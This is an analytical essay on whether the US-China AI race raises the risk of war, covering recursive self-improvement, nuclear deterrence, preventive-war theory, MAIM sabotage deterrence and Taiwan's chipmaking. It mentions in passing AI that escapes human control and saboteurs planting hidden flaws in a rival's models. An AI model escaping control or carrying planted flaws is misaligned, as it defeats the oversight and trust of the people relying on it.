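In a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "drastically faster", unless the acceleration came later or fell short of a doubling. But many people in the industry expect more acceleration. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

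*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

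Efficient algorithms affect the search for better ones in two ways. They usually make it harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. But they also produce stronger AI, which helps with the search. The total feedback is:

E = s + b × c

The first term, *s*, is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. The second is *b* times *c*, where *b* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities and *c* is the effect of those abilities on the discovery of algorithms. Each letter gives the percentage change in the result when its cause rises by 1 per cent.

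Progress accelerates by itself if E is above 1. Suppose efficiency is growing by 50 per cent a year. By the time it has doubled, growth will have slowed to about 35 per cent a year if E is 0.5, or risen to about 71 per cent if E is 1.5.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that E passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and they see signs that it is rising. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, so 9 per cent a point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and 15 per cent would make it about seven times as productive. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and in a note for METR (2026) they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

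A small experiment by METR, described by The Decoder, shows how hard the remaining work can be. Contributors to an open project had made a small language model train 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further gain of 1 per cent took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the task, enough to pay a person for a gain of about 4 per cent, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to apple-picking robots that so far reach only the low branches. Both pieces of work date from early 2026 or shortly after, and newer models may do better.

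### Would the lead grow?

Faster progress can widen the capability gap even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose Chinese models remain seven months behind while models in both countries start improving three times as fast. The gap would then equal 21 months of progress at today's pace.

The lead in months could also grow, because AI systems that do research run on chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's advantage in computing power at nine to one, between the overall and training ratios given earlier. Parrack expects this advantage to increasingly speed up research, since a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. But nine times the chips wouldn't make research nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible constraints, including a lack of good data and the need for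 human judgement about which ideas to try.

China could also close the gap by copying. Besides distillation, ChinaTalk mentions spies who steal secrets or model weights, and ideas that spread at San Francisco house parties. Stealing the weights could eliminate the lead in a day, although China would still need chips to run many copies. Amodei cited better security for the weights as one reason for delaying Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

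Distillation would help China less if rapid recursive self-improvement began. American companies could keep their best models for their own research, and Chinese developers couldn't train their own models on the answers of models they had no access to. Theft would then matter more, because it would be one of the few ways left to catch up.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would deliberately slow the leader. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would total six to nine months if all research stopped each time, about as long as the whole American lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models would keep working. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also doubts that China would advance the frontier very fast if it did catch up.

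### From a better model to a better weapon

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Judging that claim requires knowing which ability China leads in, by how much and for how long, and whether the other side has a countermeasure. AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, which a better model doesn't supply.

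He is right about the passage he quotes. Amodei's drone example also fits China better than the United States, because China already has the factories to build drones in huge numbers. A Chinese lead in AI would add to that strength, whereas the United States would still be short of factories even if it led in AI. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about a Chinese lead than as a case for what an American lead would bring.

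A country can lose a short lead in AI if it takes longer to turn designs into working weapons. Suppose an American model designs a much better drone, and a Chinese model comes up with an equally good design seven months later. If each country needs three years to put its drone into service, the United States keeps its seven-month lead. If China needs only two years, its drone enters service five months before the American one.

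The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm would be delayed by manufacturing and then by thousands of decisions inside an armed force, where people disagree and know different things. He thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more productive. AI could shorten these delays if it learned to run factories and robots as well as it writes code. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that models could improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other tasks.

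Cyber attacks could bring an advantage much sooner, because they don't depend on building weapons in factories. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy. The tests described earlier support a weaker claim, since the networks the model attacked were small and undefended. Fearon accepts that if only one side could shut down its enemy's sensors and command systems, this could greatly help its conventional forces for a time. But when both sides can hack, neither can be sure that its own systems will work when needed, which he thinks would make a complex operation such as an invasion less tempting.

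Any new tool also has to get from a company to the armed forces. The strongest model may belong to a company whose models the Pentagon can't easily use, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

An AI lead could still matter a great deal in a conflict over Taiwan without being decisive against China or the United States as a whole. Fearon gives the example of China using better targeting to knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war. He guesses that defenders would gain more once both sides had the technology, because attackers have to come into the open.

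### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon uses this example to argue that even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. He says a crisis between nuclear powers resembles an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can hold out against a stronger opponent. An AI lead could change this only if it took away the rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

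Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that a country could turn a lead in AI into a decisive military advantage in three ways. It could destroy its rival's weapons before they launched, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

China has roughly 600 warheads, by the Pentagon's count. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would be an extraordinary military success, but it would leave:

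600 × 0.05 = 30 warheads

Some of those might be on shorter-range missiles that can reach Guam or Japan but not the American mainland. Missile defence would also stop some of the rest, and it wouldn't have to be perfect if the first strike had left few of them. The last column of the table assumes it stops 80 per cent of the surviving warheads, which is probably generous.

| Share destroyed on the ground or at sea | Warheads left | Left after missile defence |
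|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 12 |
| 95% | 30 | 6 |
| 99% | 6 | About 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 on average | 0.1 on average |

Six warheads could kill millions of people. To have an even chance of destroying all 600 in the first strike, an attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one, if each warhead's survival were independent of the others'. In practice, many warheads share a submarine or a base. For the same average chance per warhead, this makes destroying all of them somewhat more likely, but one mistake could leave a dozen warheads rather than one.

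#### Silos and mobile missiles

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening the shelters, hiding the weapons and building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate warheads have made hardening less effective, better sensors have made hiding less effective, and arms cuts after the Cold War left fewer targets to destroy. China is now reversing the decline in targets by building more weapons.

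AI would make little difference to an attack on China's roughly 350 new silos, because satellites already show where they are. If one American warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two would have a 96 per cent chance, assuming their failures were unrelated. Firing two at each silo would take about 700 warheads and leave about 14 silos intact. China could try to launch the missiles before the warheads landed.

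Mobile missiles are harder to hit. They travel on large trucks that can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. A truck that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, about the flight time of a long-range missile. The attacker therefore has to keep watching it or strike from much closer. AI could help more with finding trucks than with silos or submarines, since it can search satellite and radar images faster than human analysts. China can respond by building decoys, moving its launchers more often and keeping them in tunnels. Fearon, drawing on a book by Edward Geist of RAND, argues that enough decoys could make the search too hard for any computer, although the mathematics behind this argument concerns the worst cases.

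#### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely works through seawater. Sound travels much further, but currents and temperature distort it, ships add noise, and designers make submarines as quiet as they can. Nuclear submarines sometimes fail to hear each other and collide.

Winter-Levy writes that AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's magnetic field, and from satellites used to search for a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. But most of these drones can't operate for long, covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and the enemy could sabotage them or confuse them with recordings of submarines. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines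 to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

China's ballistic missile submarines are vulnerable to tracking because they are generally noisier than American ones and have to pass between the islands of the First Island Chain to reach the open Pacific. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s for similar reasons. But China can keep its submarines close to home, where its own ships and sensors protect them. Each carries 12 missiles, so even one that escaped could do terrible damage.

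#### Command networks and missile defence

A cyber attack on command networks might stop China from ordering a launch. Fearon thinks governments can protect these networks by isolating them further from other systems and giving crews printed codes. An attack would also probably disable the networks only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the networks recovered.

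AI could improve missile defence by telling real warheads from decoys and directing interceptors to them, but it can't create more interceptors. The United States had 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles in 2025, and firing four at each warhead would use them all on the first 11. China could also choose weapons that avoid these interceptors, such as underwater drones or hypersonic missiles that change course. Fearon suggests that a country might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

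#### If AI moves too fast to answer

These countermeasures take time. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could end the mutual vulnerability that has restrained the great powers since the 1950s. Lalwani also accepts that a very fast take-off in AI could "really change the calculus". A new class of submarine takes many years to build, so a country that suddenly found its submarines easy to track couldn't replace them in time. But it could send more launchers out of their garrisons within days and make decoys within months. The attacker would also need time to build new sensors, unless AI could find the weapons in data from existing ones.

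The attacker would also have to trust a plan that nobody could test in full. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. One undetected submarine could destroy several American cities, and testing the plan on a few targets would warn China. A leader might still attack if war seemed unavoidable, which is one reason an AI lead could be dangerous without being decisive. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, say that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, and want Washington to prepare for hard cases.

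### What Chinese leaders believe

The belief that whoever first reaches AGI wins is especially common among American policymakers and think tanks, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. China's published policies put wide use of AI first, which fits what Kyle Chan told Congress about Chinese priorities. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. When Xi called for self-reliance in AI that April, he also stressed practical applications.

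China's emphasis on using AI may come partly from necessity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to both Beijing's policy and Chinese developers' shortage of chips and money. A government that can't win a race to build the largest models has good reason to compete at something else, whatever it thinks those models could do. Its priorities might change if chips became plentiful.

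Some Chinese executives sound much more like their American counterparts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Both men need to attract investment and talented staff, so they have reasons to announce ambitious goals, but their views probably reach officials.

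Outsiders cannot be sure what Xi and his generals say about AGI in private, but public evidence suggests they are more likely to see AI as a source of economic and military strength that builds over years than as a race that one model will settle. If so, they would have less reason to panic over an American lead of a few months. They could still fear the computing power and military systems behind that lead, and their view could change quickly if American models began to improve themselves much faster.

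## Would a race for advanced AI tempt either side to attack?

American or Chinese leaders might attack if they believed that the other side's AI would soon leave them helpless and that an attack could prevent this without starting a nuclear war. Neither government seems to hold both beliefs today, so the risk of a deliberate attack is probably low. That risk could rise quickly, though, because it depends on what a few people expect AI to do.

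Such an attack would start a preventive war, one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later.

### Why states fight when they could make a deal

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that know this don't simply agree beforehand on the settlement they expect a war to produce. (He is the same James Fearon who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence.)

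Suppose two states dispute something worth 10. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. The stronger state can then expect 7 − 1 = 6 from a war, and the weaker 3 − 1 = 2. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 6 and 8 leaves both better off than fighting. An expected gain from war therefore doesn't by itself explain why a state would attack, since a deal could give it the same gain without the losses from fighting.

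Fearon found two convincing reasons why sensible governments might still fail to reach the deal. One is that each government knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and both have reasons to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russia's weak points, but revealing it would have given away the plan. AI could create a similar problem, especially in cyber warfare. A state that proved it could break into its rival's command network would also show the rival which flaw to fix.

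The other reason is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, and no court can enforce a deal, so a bargain made today may not hold. The two governments could therefore fight even if they understood each other perfectly. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Beijing might fear, for example, that a United States with far stronger AI could dictate terms on trade or Taiwan without going to war.

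### A worked example

Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 a year, for ever. Each counts next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war keeps all of it. The declining state would win with a probability of 0.6 now, but only 0.3 from next year on. If a war costs it *c*, then:

War now = 0.6 × 10 − c = 6 − c  
Best possible peace = 1 + 0.9 × (3 − c)

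The 1 in the second line is this year's whole prize, the most the rising state can hand over now. From next year, the rising state will offer the other side only what a war at the new odds would be worth to it, 3 − c, which is just enough to prevent a war. That term never falls below zero, because the rising state can't take more than the whole prize.

| Cost of war | War now | Best possible peace | What the declining state does |
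|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | Attacks |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Attacks |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | Keeps the peace |

When war has a cost of 1, the declining state attacks, even though a permanent split of the prize could leave both states better off. If the declining state received 0.55 a year, its share would be worth 5.5, more than the 5 it expects from war. But both sides know that the rising state could demand more next year.

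Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same condition covers several causes of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more, within one period, than the amount the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by 0.03 a year, from 0.6 to 0.3 over ten years, peace in the first year would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (5.7 − 1) = 5.23, compared with 5 from war. Peace would also be worth more than war in every later year. If AI strengthens armed forces as slowly as most earlier technologies did, it may cause a large shift in power without giving either side a good moment to attack.

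The result also depends on which side bargains harder. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything that peace saves. Powell's condition allows the rising state to offer as much as it credibly can, keeping only what it could get by fighting. If war costs each side 1, peace is then worth up to 4.6 to the declining state. That is still less than 5, but a peaceful bargain becomes possible once the cost to each side passes about 1.2. The tipping point in this example is therefore a cost to each side of between about 1.2 and 5.

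A rising state can also make itself less threatening. Fearon notes that it may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, much as European powers once let their rivals take territory to offset their own gains. An American government worried about a Chinese attack could offer access to its models or slow its own progress, as long as Beijing could verify this.

### What nuclear weapons and doubt change

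Nuclear weapons greatly increase the losses a war could bring, but an attacker may think it can avoid a nuclear response. Suppose a conventional attack would bring the attacker losses of 1, and a nuclear war would add another 100, ten times the value of the whole prize. A 4 per cent chance of nuclear war then raises the expected losses to 5, the point at which attacking stops being worthwhile. A leader who thought the chance was only 1 per cent would still attack. The risk of nuclear war is one reason sabotage might look more tempting than open war.

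Nuclear weapons also give the side that is falling behind less to fear from the future. If its second strike guaranteed it at least half the prize, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and it would have no reason to attack even at a cost of 1. An AI system that threatened the second strike would remove that guarantee, which is why the possibility of a decisive lead matters so much.

The example assumes that a war settles everything, but an attack on data centres might only delay the rival's rise. With a one-year delay, the declining state could enjoy the whole prize for one more year at best, which would raise the value of peace from 2.8 to about 3.5. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if the attacker's expected losses, including those from possible retaliation, were less than about 0.7.

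Doubt about whether the shift will come reduces the temptation to attack, but less than one might expect. Suppose the declining state thinks its odds may fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.6. If the cost of war is 1, it still attacks when it puts the chance of the fall above 19 per cent. If the cost is 4, the threshold rises to 44 per cent. Doubt therefore does more to prevent an attack when war is more costly. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* likewise concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks.

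### How likely is a preventive attack?

Zachary Burdette, who led the RAND work on military AI described earlier, applied this reasoning to AGI with his colleague Demelash in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A second version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgement.

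Their framework has four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in full in *Import AI 430* (2025). The most important is how leaders expect the balance of power to shift. Pressure to attack is greatest if they think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think it will come fast and the first country to get it will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the country behind has time to catch up, and the pressure falls.

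The next two variables are how well an attack would work and how much the attacker would lose by it. Both depend partly on the target. A country whose AI depends on a few exposed data centres is easier to set back than one with many protected sites. The last variable is whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. Conflict here includes the rival using its strength to make intolerable demands without attacking, much like the peace that Fearon's declining state fears.

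Burdette and Demelash also found that a country was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That seems plausible. A country that already had AGI would know what it could do and might expect to win with few losses using its new weapons, while a country without it would have to act on a forecast and fight with older weapons. If this is right, Washington should worry about its own temptation to attack as well as Beijing's, since the United States is more likely to develop AGI first.

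Others think the danger is greater. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory, particularly his account of commitment problems, to argue that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also imply that it would be dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, the losing side has strong reason to fight before it loses. Doubting that such an advantage is possible weakens both the worry about war and the case for racing.

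#### Beliefs and reality

Leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues, according to the editors' summary, that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike was not technically feasible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon worries less about great-power war than about AGI helping individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

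Clark concludes from the RAND research that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but could also convince them that they must attack. He doesn't think secrecy is the obvious answer, and it would probably fail because American AI companies advertise their ambitions. A better approach would be to tell leaders about both the promise of AI and its limits, including the difficulty of destroying every nuclear submarine.

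Contributors to the same collection disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do, and that a quick and open race might shorten it. Brundage, by contrast, thinks speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but a government that thinks it is close to a decisive advantage has strong reasons to hide its progress.

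### What history can and can't tell us

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to end it. Some American officers and officials wanted to attack first. When the navy secretary called for preventive war in 1950, President Truman's government disowned the call, and President Eisenhower's National Security Council formally rejected the idea in 1954.

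Washington then faced a similar choice over China. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out Moscow about stopping China's nuclear programme, and American officials studied ways to attack it. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the next month. Five years later a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack them.

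Governments have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker opponents. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The strike on Iraq may also have backfired. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that it led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and more determined weapons programme. An attack on AI data centres could similarly lead the target country to continue its AI work in secret.

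The refusals to attack are encouraging, especially those from the years when only America had the bomb. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because a new nuclear power gains the ability to deter an attack while its rivals keep theirs. A country that feared a rival's AGI might expect to lose its own ability to deter, which is a stronger reason to take risks.

German leaders were more willing to risk war in 1914 because they feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong. Fearon doubts that this fear alone would have caused the war, because the Germans still hoped that Russia would back down. He thinks that such preventive motives mostly make leaders more willing to gamble when they also have another quarrel. An American or Chinese leader worried about AI might likewise take more risks in a crisis over Taiwan without ever deciding to attack data centres.

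#### Disputed statistics

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them, or 75 per cent, ended in war. Critics object to his choice of cases and to his view of who was rising, and 16 is a small sample. Both of his cases since 1945 ended without war, and nuclear weapons may explain that better than anything in the earlier cases. The 75 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of war between the United States and China.

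Studies disagree about whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 great-power disputes that came with an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 without one. Other researchers objected that he had counted each world war as many separate disputes between pairs of countries. Using a different method in 1983, Paul Diehl found that only a quarter of disputes with arms races ended in war, and that most wars broke out without an arms race. Susan Sample later found a link before the Second World War but not after it. Even a firm link wouldn't prove that arms races cause wars, because countries also arm when they expect to fight.

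### Why both sides keep racing

The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race itself. In the model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to hurry and spend less effort on safety, and exactly one of them gets there first.

As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the country that develops it first and 4 to the other, which copies or buys it later. If both countries hurry or neither does, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, it has an 80 per cent chance. AGI built in a hurry also harms both countries equally.

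| Damage to each country from hasty AGI | Both careful | Hurry while the rival is careful | Stay careful while the rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2 |

If the damage is 2, each country does better by hurrying no matter what the other does, so both hurry and end up with 5 instead of 7. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the damage is 5, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is careful too, but hurries if it expects the other to hurry. This matches the main finding of Abraham and colleagues that when the perceived risks of AGI outweigh the reward for being first, the race may continue but cooperation becomes more stable.

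The two situations call for different policies. In the first, the race will end only if inspections come with penalties or both sides become more worried about the damage. In the second, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, so reliable inspections might be enough to end the race.

Their model leaves out attacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds them and gets a bleaker result. Each side's best choice is to sabotage the other, even though mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth. "Wonder weapons", possible pre-emptive strikes and repeated play all make this worse.

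Repeated dealings often help people cooperate because cheating can be punished later, but they might not help if one attack could leave the other side unable to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would be safer still if he killed the other by shooting him in the back. The argument applies to AI only if losing the race once would be permanent. Root finds some room for cooperation when the model includes growing dangers to both sides, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

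### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, starting perhaps with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this would deter every country from trying. They believe something like this situation already exists, and that governments should make it more stable.

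Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own odds for each. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, although the roles could be reversed:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 per cent).
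- If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these estimates, which are personal guesses, gives a chance of about 25 per cent that threats or attacks will slow AI development in this way. Delaney adds that Russia may have even more reason for sabotage than China does, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

#### Would China expect to lose everything?

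China's nuclear weapons are the main reason to think the race wouldn't lead to an attack. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, according to Delaney, so Beijing might not notice the danger in time. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) reply that China watches American AI closely and would probably have months to see progress accelerating. But if progress were slow enough, China could keep up by copying or stealing models and would not need to attack.

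#### When would it attack?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could add computing power in small steps, none of them large enough to justify a war. Delaney records two replies to this problem. The first is that unclear limits can still deter, as when Russian pilots stay cautious without knowing exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. The second is that China could make its limits clearer by starting with cyber attacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

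Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds the missing threshold much more worrying. He repeats an objection he made with his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and either could misread what it saw. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

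#### Could an attack work?

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. According to Delaney's summary of the opposing case, the most important computing power sits in a few places, which saboteurs could damage. They could also plant hidden flaws, or merely claim to have, and leave the Americans unable to trust their own models for military work. The United States could respond by moving training underground or spreading it over many sites, but that would take time and money.

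MAIM would most likely take the form of small-scale sabotage, since governments already attack each other's computers and usually avoid war. But small attacks might delay a rival's AI project by only a few weeks. Larger ones could delay it by months or years and would carry a much greater risk of escalation. For MAIM to work, an attack must be severe enough to stop a country from winning the AI race but mild enough that its government doesn't retaliate. Such attacks may be possible, but no one has shown that either side could rely on them.

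Mazarr's deepest objection is to the comparison with the Cold War, when mutual assured destruction helped to keep the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would have both sides constantly prepared to strike first. Its supporters can answer that the threat is meant to make an attack unnecessary, but it was easier to deter a nuclear attack than it is to deter an AI training run.

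### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a different policy, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI projects. Washington would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep up with its progress, and make American society, including its data centres and power grids, more resilient to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, some of which would take years to have military effects, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to act or lose everything.

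Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar approach. The United States would strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy is meant to give the country a good chance of surviving whatever the race produces, including an enemy's temporary lead, rather than to win the race or slow it.

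In the worked example, both policies make an attack less effective and the future less frightening. The promise not to attack is their weakest part. It is meant to solve a commitment problem but suffers from the same problem, because a government that came to fear for its survival would break it. Resilience doesn't depend on trust, but it has limits too. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so losing a few large data centres would hurt it more, and spreading scarce chips over many sites would make frontier training harder. If one side began building underground data centres, a worried rival might also attack before they were finished.

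MAIM and resilience conflict in practice. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would not give them the best cyber security, so that rivals could see what was happening inside. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend data centres. American companies are already trying to protect their models from Chinese spies, which also makes it harder for Beijing to check what they are building. Besides protection and threats, Mueller's chapter adds the possibility of making peace more rewarding, for example through openness or agreements to share technology. Sharing would reduce the fear of being left behind more directly than protecting data centres would, but it would also give away part of the lead that the chip controls are meant to preserve.

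## Do Taiwan's chip factories and the chip controls make war more or less likely?

Most of the advanced chips in AI data centres come from factories in Taiwan, within easy range of China's missiles. Those factories probably make an invasion a little less likely, because a war would wreck them and hurt every large economy, including China's. The chip controls weaken that restraint, since Beijing has less to lose from a halt in production if Chinese companies can't buy the best chips anyway. The controls also give Beijing a new reason for a blockade, which would deny those chips to American companies too. Both effects look small compared with the dispute over who governs Taiwan.

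### Where the most advanced chips come from

Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the world's high-end chips, according to BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US*. BGR gives no source, but the figure is close to an American industry estimate that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make chips below 10 nanometres in 2019. (Chipmakers label each generation in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer chips.) The share has probably fallen slightly since TSMC opened its factory in Arizona.

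Arizona supplies 10 to 12 per cent of TSMC's output, according to a more recent estimate that Handel Jones, who runs a chip research firm, gave the New York Times. The Taiwanese outlet SETN relayed his estimate on 5 December 2026.

| Factory | Technology | Wafers a month | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 2 and 3 nanometres | 250,000–300,000 | In production |
| TSMC, Arizona, first factory | 4 nanometres | About 30,000 | In production |
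| TSMC, Arizona, second factory | 3 nanometres | Not given | Due by the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 3 nanometres | 6,000 at first | Due in December 2028 |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nanometres | Not given | AI chips due in April 2028 or later |

TSMC's Arizona site gives the United States less protection than its output suggests. Its chips still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Until TSMC finishes a packaging plant in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan would hold up American-made chips too. Taiwanese rules also require TSMC to keep its foreign factories at least one generation behind its factories in Taiwan.

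On 4 December President Trump attended a ceremony for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona site and said the company would spend $365 billion there. TSMC confirmed only $265 billion and has no timeline for reaching it, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reported that Taiwan's economy minister doubts the United States will ever match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan.

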